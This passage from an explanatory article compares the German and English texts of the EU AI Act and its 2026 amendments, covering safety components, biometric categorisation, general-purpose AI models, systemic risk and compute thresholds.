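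| Version | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, kept in 2026 | "einen Bestandteil eines Produkts oder KI-Systems" | "a component of a product or of an AI system" |
| 2024, kept in 2026: function | "eine Sicherheitsfunktion", with the verb "erfüllt" | "fulfils a safety function" |
| 2024, kept in 2026: failure | "dessen Ausfall oder Störung" endangers people's health and safety, or property | "the failure or malfunctioning of which" does so |
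| Added in 2026 | "erfüllt ein Bauteil dann eine Sicherheitsfunktion, wenn seine Zweckbestimmung darin besteht" | "a component fulfils a safety function where its intended purpose is" |
| Added in 2026: the purpose | "abzuwenden oder zu mindern", with *Risiken* as the object | "to prevent or mitigate risks" |

The English uses "component" throughout, but the German begins with *Bestandteil* and switches to *Bauteil* in the new clause. A *Bestandteil* is any constituent part, including an ingredient or a clause in a contract. A *Bauteil* is usually a technical part built into something, such as a valve or a circuit board.

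The new clause almost certainly covers software as well as hardware, despite the word *Bauteil*. It explains a safety function "for the purposes of this definition", and the definition starts from the broader *Bestandteil*. Recitals 20 and 43 of the AI Omnibus also call an AI system a *Bauteil* of a product, although an AI system may consist entirely of software. The drafters probably took *Bauteil* from the defined word *Sicherheitsbauteil* without noticing the change.

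Under the new clause, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider intended for it. A program that monitors a lift's brakes to prevent accidents has a safety function, but one that predicts where passengers will be waiting does not, because its purpose is to shorten waiting times. According to recital 7, being part of a regulated product is not enough.

A new Article 6(1a) adds a list of exclusions. AI systems do not count as safety components if their only use is for non-safety aspects of:

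- user assistance;
- performance optimisation;
- service efficiency;
- automation or convenience;
- quality control.

Recital 7 has a similar list but applies "non-safety" only to quality control. A company that reads only the recital could conclude that automation is always exempt, but the article is narrower and takes precedence. For "service efficiency", the German article uses *Leistungseffizienz*, which sounds more like efficient performance. The recital uses the clearer *Dienstleistungseffizienz*.

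A component also qualifies as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever purpose the provider gives it. Article 6(1b) repeats this for health and safety. If a fault in the waiting-time program could make the lift move with its doors open, the program would be a safety component despite its harmless purpose.

The English and German versions differ again in Article 6(1b). In English, the paragraph applies "notwithstanding paragraph 1a", so it overrides the exclusions. The German has "unbeschadet des Absatzes 1a", which normally means "without prejudice to paragraph 1a" and leaves the exclusions intact. The German text also uses *unbeschadet* for "without prejudice to" in Article 111(2). *Ungeachtet* ("regardless of") would have been a better translation of "notwithstanding".

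A provider could argue from the German wording that a convenience function stays exempt even if its failure is dangerous. The argument is weak because it would leave Article 6(1b) with almost no purpose, and because the definition in Article 3(14) already covers components whose failure is dangerous.

### The new dates

The AI Omnibus postpones the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The high-risk rules now apply from:

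- **2 December 2027** for systems under Article 6(2) and Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026;
- **2 August 2028** for systems under Article 6(1) and Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027.

Recital 40 justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. One provision, Article 6(5), is exempt from the postponement. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

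### Biometric categorisation: the missing "nicht"

Article 3(40) defines a *System zur biometrischen Kategorisierung* (biometric categorisation system). Some of these systems, including those that infer a person's race or political opinions, have been illegal since 2 February 2025. Others are high-risk, and transparency duties also apply.

The English definition exempts a system that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The German text of 2024 omitted the word *nicht* ("not"), which turned this exemption into a condition. The European Union inserted the word in a corrigendum published on 9 October 2025.

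The corrected German text applies "sofern es sich nicht um eine Nebenfunktion eines anderen kommerziellen Dienstes handelt" (roughly "provided that it is not an ancillary function of another commercial service"), and then continues with *und* ("and") and the words "unbedingt erforderlich" ("strictly necessary"). On a literal reading, *nicht* negates only the part about the ancillary function, so the system would have to be strictly necessary to be covered.

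The table shows when a system counts as a biometric categorisation system under each wording.

| The categorisation is… | English | German, July 2024 | German, October 2025, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| ancillary and strictly necessary | No | Yes | No |
| ancillary but not strictly necessary | Yes | No | No |
| not ancillary but strictly necessary | Yes | No | Yes |
| neither ancillary nor strictly necessary | Yes | No | No |

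The original German gave the wrong answer in all four cases. The corrected German, read literally, is still wrong in two.

An online glasses shop might use a try-on filter that sorts customers by face shape so that the frames fit the picture. The filter is ancillary to the sale and, if it cannot work without the sorting, strictly necessary. Recital 16 describes try-on filters in online marketplaces as a typical ancillary feature. The English text and the corrected German text exempt the filter, but the original German text covered it.

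Now suppose that the filter also guesses customers' ethnic origin to choose advertisements, which is not technically necessary for showing glasses. The English definition covers this use, but the literal German does not. The last row shows a more serious gap. Software whose only function is to sort passers-by by presumed ethnic origin is neither ancillary to nor necessary for anything else. It is an obvious target of the rules, but the literal German leaves it out.

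German grammar allows a reading that matches the English, because *nicht* can negate two linked statements together, as in "wenn er nicht anruft und absagt", which can mean "unless he calls and cancels". In Article 3(40) this reading is a little strained because the two halves of the clause have different verbs. A court would still very probably choose it, since it fits the other language versions and the purpose of the rule. The phrase *es sei denn* ("unless"), which the German definition of *Betreiber* already uses, would have avoided the problem.

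Ukrow's commentary reprints the uncorrected text, but its discussion of *biometrische Daten* is also relevant to the try-on filter. The Act requires such data to be obtained through "special technical" procedures. Ukrow argues that ordinary photo, video or sound recording on a smartphone is not enough, and that the procedure must aim at identification, verification, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. A filter that only places glasses over a camera image might therefore involve no biometric data.

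This limit is sensible, but it is circular for categorisation. Whether data are biometric would depend on whether the procedure aims at biometric categorisation, and the Act defines biometric categorisation by the use of biometric data.

### The debate over scope

In the German debate, industry associations have used *Hochrisiko* mainly to mean extra cost and paperwork. Machinery makers and their association, the VDMA, argued that product law already covered the safety of their machines and objected to *Doppelregulierung* ("double regulation"). Employers' associations complained that Annex III treats too much ordinary personnel software as high-risk. Trade unions and consumer groups answered that people need protection from software that affects their jobs or access to services, even if it cannot physically injure anyone.

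Both sides can find support in the AI Omnibus. Recital 7 says the old definition of a safety component risked making the high-risk class too wide. But recital 37 says the AI Act does not merely repeat product law, and lists risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. If a system works well on average, a conventional safety test may not detect that it fails for some groups of people.

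Besides the later dates and the narrower definition, industry gained a new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law gives equal or better protection. Machinery also moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly.

Opponents of narrower duties succeeded in keeping the registration requirement for systems under the Article 6(3) exception. The Commission had proposed to abolish it, and the EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that this would reduce accountability. Registration is "unerlässlich" ("indispensable") according to recital 22 of the final text, although the form is shorter. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the provider decides whether the exception applies and an authority can hardly check that decision without knowing about it.

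For machinery, the result depends on AI requirements that the Commission must still add to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the requirements of the AI Act and offer a consistent level of protection. In the English text, they must apply "by 2 August 2028", which allows an earlier start. The German wording, "ab dem 2. August 2028" ("from 2 August 2028"), does not allow an earlier start.

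## KI-Modelle mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck and systemisches Risiko

The *Hochrisiko* class depends on what an AI system is for. That test does not suit the large models behind chatbots and agents, because their makers do not build them for a single use. The KI-VO therefore has a separate chapter on *KI-Modelle mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck* (general-purpose AI models), whose duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties fall on the *Anbieter* (providers) of models with *systemisches Risiko* (systemic risk).

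### The definition

The table gives the main parts of Article 3(63). The English is the Official Journal wording as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a Bundesnetzagentur page for companies. The German comes from the May 2024 text, which the European Parliament and Council adopted that June.

| German | English |
|---|---|
| "mit einer großen Datenmenge unter umfassender Selbstüberwachung", as an example of training | "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", as an example of training |
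| "eine erhebliche allgemeine Verwendbarkeit" | "significant generality" |
| "ein breites Spektrum unterschiedlicher Aufgaben kompetent zu erfüllen" | "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" |
| "in eine Vielzahl nachgelagerter Systeme oder Anwendungen", with the verb "integriert" | "integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" |
| Exception before market launch: "Forschungs- und Entwicklungstätigkeiten oder die Konzipierung von Prototypen" | Exception before market launch: "research, development or prototyping activities" |

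The German definition requires "considerable general usability" (*Verwendbarkeit*) where the English has "significant generality". Unlike generality, usability depends on who wants to use the model as well as on what it can do. A newly trained language model that only continues text and does not yet follow instructions has broad abilities but is awkward to use, so its developer could argue from the German wording that the definition does not cover it. The argument would probably fail, because the rest of the definition concerns the model's range of tasks and its suitability for other products.

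The Slovenian text had the same problem. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), a draft correction of 12 December, replaces the Slovenian for "general usability" in Article 3(63) with the word for "generality". The Council used its procedure for obvious errors. The draft covers only Dutch and Slovenian, although the German text has the same wording.

*Selbstüberwachung* is a correct technical term that a layperson can easily misread. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a developer hides the next word of a text and has the model predict it, so nobody needs to label the data by hand. German computer scientists call this *selbstüberwachtes Lernen*. But *Überwachung* is also the everyday word for monitoring and surveillance, and *umfassend* means "comprehensive" rather than "at scale". *Umfassende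 Selbstüberwachung* can therefore sound as if the model monitors itself thoroughly, which would be a safety feature. Two points later, the German definition of systemic risk uses the clearer *in großem Umfang* for "at scale".

### Where generality begins

The Act sets no fixed numerical threshold for generality, but Recital 98 suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision.

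The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, the *Leitlinien zum Umfang der Verpflichtungen für Anbieter von KI-Modellen mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck*, use a different indicator. A model normally counts as a *KI-Modell mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck* if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training exceeded that figure.

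Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the Anbieter of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Recital 109 then limits the company's duties to the modification. The guidelines show how the Commission, which enforces this chapter, understands it, but they do not bind the courts.

The German vocabulary is unsettled. The Commission's German web page for the guidelines uses *Verpflichtungen* for "obligations", while the Act's headings use *Pflichten*. For "scope", the page uses *Umfang* in the title and *Anwendungsbereich* in the text below.

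### Two German words for "purpose"

English uses "purpose" in both "general-purpose AI model" and "intended purpose", but German uses *Verwendungszweck* in the first term and *Zweckbestimmung* for the second. A *Zweckbestimmung* is a purpose that the provider determines (*bestimmt*), while a *Verwendungszweck* is the purpose for which someone uses a thing. Germans know the latter word best from bank transfers, where it labels the payment reference field.

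The separate words *Verwendungszweck* and *Zweckbestimmung* make a legal distinction easier to see. Article 3(12) defines *Zweckbestimmung* (intended purpose) only for systems, so a model has none in the Act's sense. Once a company builds the model into a product, that product has an intended purpose, and its high-risk classification may depend on that purpose.

The German text does not always distinguish *Verwendungszweck* from *Zweckbestimmung*. In the May 2024 version, Articles 52(3) and 52(5) each use *KI-Modell mit allgemeiner Zweckbestimmung* once. The slip should have no legal effect, because both paragraphs also use the correct term. The German correction of October 2025 did not address it. The September draft of that correction (Council of the European Union, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2025) makes three changes to the German text, none of them in the chapter on models.

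### Model and system

Article 3(66) defines a *KI-System mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck* (general-purpose AI system) as a system that builds on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, either directly or inside other systems. ChatGPT is such a system, and the GPT models behind it are general-purpose models.

Suppose a software firm uses a GPT model to build a program that only screens job applications. The model remains a general-purpose model, and OpenAI remains its Anbieter. The program is a high-risk system with a narrow purpose. The firm is the program's Anbieter and, in relation to the model, a *nachgelagerter Anbieter* (downstream provider).

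The AI Office supervises the models and many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most systems. Recital 24 of the AI Omnibus, by the European Parliament and Council, adds that the AI Office should be able to set up an EU-level *KI-Reallabor* (regulatory sandbox) for the systems it supervises.

Under Article 3(49), a *schwerwiegender Vorfall* (serious incident) is an incident or malfunction of an AI system, but Article 55 requires providers of AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The English text has the same mismatch between system and model.

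### From Basismodell to the final term

The Commission's proposal of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council added them in its position of December 2022, under the name *KI-System mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck*. The Council's definition depended on whether the provider intended the system to perform "allgemein anwendbare Funktionen" ("generally applicable functions"), such as speech recognition or translation, so a plain transcription program could have qualified.

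The Council adopted its position, which used the phrase *mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck* ("general-purpose") for AI systems, a few days after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed rules for the "foundation model" (*Basismodell*). Stanford researchers had introduced the English term in 2021. Parliament kept a separate definition of a general-purpose AI system. The final law dropped *Basismodell* and applied the Council's phrase to models as well as systems.

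*Terminologie Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German government terminology sheet on the transparency platform FragDenStaat, was written between these versions. It is undated, but it quotes the Council's definition and mentions ChatGPT, so it probably dates from 2023. It describes *KI-Basismodelle* as models trained on a very large amount of unspecific data and adaptable to quite different uses, and concludes: "Entspricht daher General Purpose AI" ("therefore corresponds to general-purpose AI").

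Equating the two terms was a reasonable shorthand at the time, but the sheet's own definitions do not quite support it, because the *Basismodell* is a model and the general-purpose AI it quotes from the Council is a system. The final law also defines the model and the system separately, and its definition of the model depends on the range of tasks the model can perform. A weather model may learn from huge amounts of data and serve as the basis for many forecasting tools. Meteorologists could reasonably call it a *Basismodell*, but it would probably lack the generality that Article 3(63) requires.

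### What German writers use instead

The full legal term *KI-Modell mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck* is awkward, especially when *mit systemischem Risiko* is added, so German writers use several shorter names.

- ***GPAI-Modell*** takes the English abbreviation and is the usual choice among lawyers. The Bundesnetzagentur also uses "GPAI" on its English page. The same letters stand for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative.
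- ***Allzweck-KI*** ("all-purpose AI") is common in journalism. It is easy to understand, but it does not show whether the writer means a model or a system. It also has a household ring, because an *Allzweckreiniger* is an all-purpose cleaner.
- ***Allgemein verwendbare KI-Modelle*** ("generally usable AI models") is close to the *Verwendbarkeit* of the definition and reads more naturally than the official term.
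- ***Basismodell*** remains common in technical writing, where it need not have the legal meaning.

*GPAI-Modell* is the safest of these in a legal text, provided the writer gives the full term once.

### Systemisches Risiko

Article 3(65) ties *systemisches Risiko* to a model's *Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft* ("high-impact capabilities"). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

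In English, it is not entirely clear whether the risk or its effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". In German, it is the effects, because the verb *können* is plural and *Risiko* is singular.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, models that copy themselves, and disinformation. The German version translates the "exploitation" of software vulnerabilities as *Ausbeutung*, the word for exploiting workers or a mine, while Article 15 uses the usual word, *Ausnutzung*.

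A more important inconsistency is in the term for high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines *Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft* as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. But in the text of May 2024, Article 51, which classifies the models, uses *Fähigkeiten mit hohem Wirkungsgrad*. *Wirkungsgrad* is an engineering term for efficiency, such as the share of a power station's fuel energy that becomes electricity. Read literally, Article 51 would cover a small model that achieves a lot with little computing power, which is almost the opposite of what the legislators meant.

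A court would very probably treat the two German phrases as the same term, since the English has "high-impact capabilities" in both places. Similarly, the Council of the European Union's December 2025 draft correction of the Slovenian text replaces "high-efficiency capabilities" with "high-impact capabilities" in two recitals and an annex, but repeats the old phrase in its corrected version of a sentence in recital 111.

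### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 *Gleitkommaoperationen* (floating-point operations), which are basic computer calculations with decimal numbers. The threshold appears to be unchanged in December 2026. The Commission's AI Omnibus proposal did not include changes to Article 51, although the Commission can adjust the figure by a delegated act.

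The number 10^25 appears as "1025" in copies that lose the raised exponent. In words, it is "ten septillion" in English and *zehn Quadrillionen* in German. A German *Quadrillion* is 10^24, while an English quadrillion is 10^15.

A common estimate for the training of a language model is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to learn from the error.

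| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Result | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model in the table would cross it with about 24 trillion tokens. The formula covers only the main training run, but under recital 111, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data also count. The provider of the smaller model would therefore have to include this compute before concluding that the model is below the threshold. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate should include only the active ones.

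The provider of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

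Article 51(2) of the German text uses *wird angenommen* ("is assumed") where the English has "shall be presumed". The usual legal term for a presumption is *Vermutung*, and Article 40 uses *vermutet* for the presumption of conformity. The difference probably has no effect, because Article 52 sets out how a provider can contest the classification.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a *qualifizierte Warnung* ("qualified alert") from the scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months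 if it has new reasons.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model classified as posing systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in German *Angriffstests* (literally "attack tests"). Open-source models classified this way lose their exemption from some of the documentation duties.

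The Bundesnetzagentur calls general-purpose models without systemic risk "normal" and says their providers must ensure that the models are "trustworthy and safe". This goes beyond Article 53, which mainly requires documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

### Hochrisiko, Systemrisiko and systemische Risiken

A model can have systemic risk even when the systems built on it are not high-risk. For example, a chatbot for holiday tips may use one of the most capable models in the world, but its purpose is not on any high-risk list. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it runs on a tiny model without systemic risk. If a company uses a model with systemic risk for CV screening, the model's provider must follow the rules for systemic risk, and the screening system's provider must follow the rules for high-risk systems.

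"Systemic risk" also has older meanings in EU law, which German partly distinguishes:

| Law | German term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| KI-VO, Article 3(65) | *systemisches Risiko* | Large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models |
| Regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, 2010 | *Systemrisiko* | Disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the economy |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | *systemische Risiken* | Risks from very large online platforms and search engines, such as harm to elections or to minors |

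In finance, the typical fear is that one bank's failure will bring down others. The German name of the European Systemic Risk Board, *Europäischer Ausschuss für Systemrisiken*, uses *Systemrisiken* rather than *systemische Risiken*. The distinction is not strict, since section 10e of the German Banking Act covers a capital buffer for *systemische Risiken*.

The AI Act's concept of systemic risk is closer to that of the Digital Services Act than to the financial one, in wording and in substance. Both acts concern harm to society, and neither requires a whole system to collapse. But the Digital Services Act measures size by users, with a threshold of 45 million a month in the EU, while the AI Act starts from computing power. The financial idea appears only at the end of recital 110, which mentions a *Kettenreaktion* (chain reaction) that could affect an entire city.

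### Praxisleitfaden and Verhaltenskodex

The Act provides for two kinds of voluntary code. A *Praxisleitfaden* (code of practice) under Article 56 helps providers of general-purpose models show that they meet their legal duties. A *Verhaltenskodex* (code of conduct) under Article 95 encourages companies to apply high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk, which the law does not require.

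*Praxisleitfaden* literally means "practical guide" and sounds more like a handbook than a set of commitments. It is also easy to confuse with *Leitlinien*, the Commission's guidelines. The German text also uses the more familiar word *Kodex*. Article 56(7) refers to *dem ganzen Kodex* ("the whole code"), and Article 56(9) in the May 2024 version has *Verhaltenskodex* for a code of practice.

The Commission's German web pages and many journalists have called the general-purpose AI code of July 2025 a *Verhaltenskodex*, perhaps out of habit, because the EU's earlier Code of Practice on Disinformation is called that in German. A reader who looks up the word in the Act will find Article 95, which has nothing to do with the 2025 code.

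The 2025 code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under Articles 53 and 55, signatories can rely on a code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. Compliance with such a standard, or with common specifications the Commission adopts under Article 41, creates a *Vermutung der Konformität* (presumption of conformity). Providers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

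The original Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it *allgemeine Gültigkeit* ("general validity") in the EU. This could have made a voluntary code almost as binding as law. The Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus removed that power and left the Commission to assess, with the KI-Gremium's advice, whether a code is adequate. Commentary from 2024 and 2025 often still mentions general validity, so it is worth checking against the amended Article 56.
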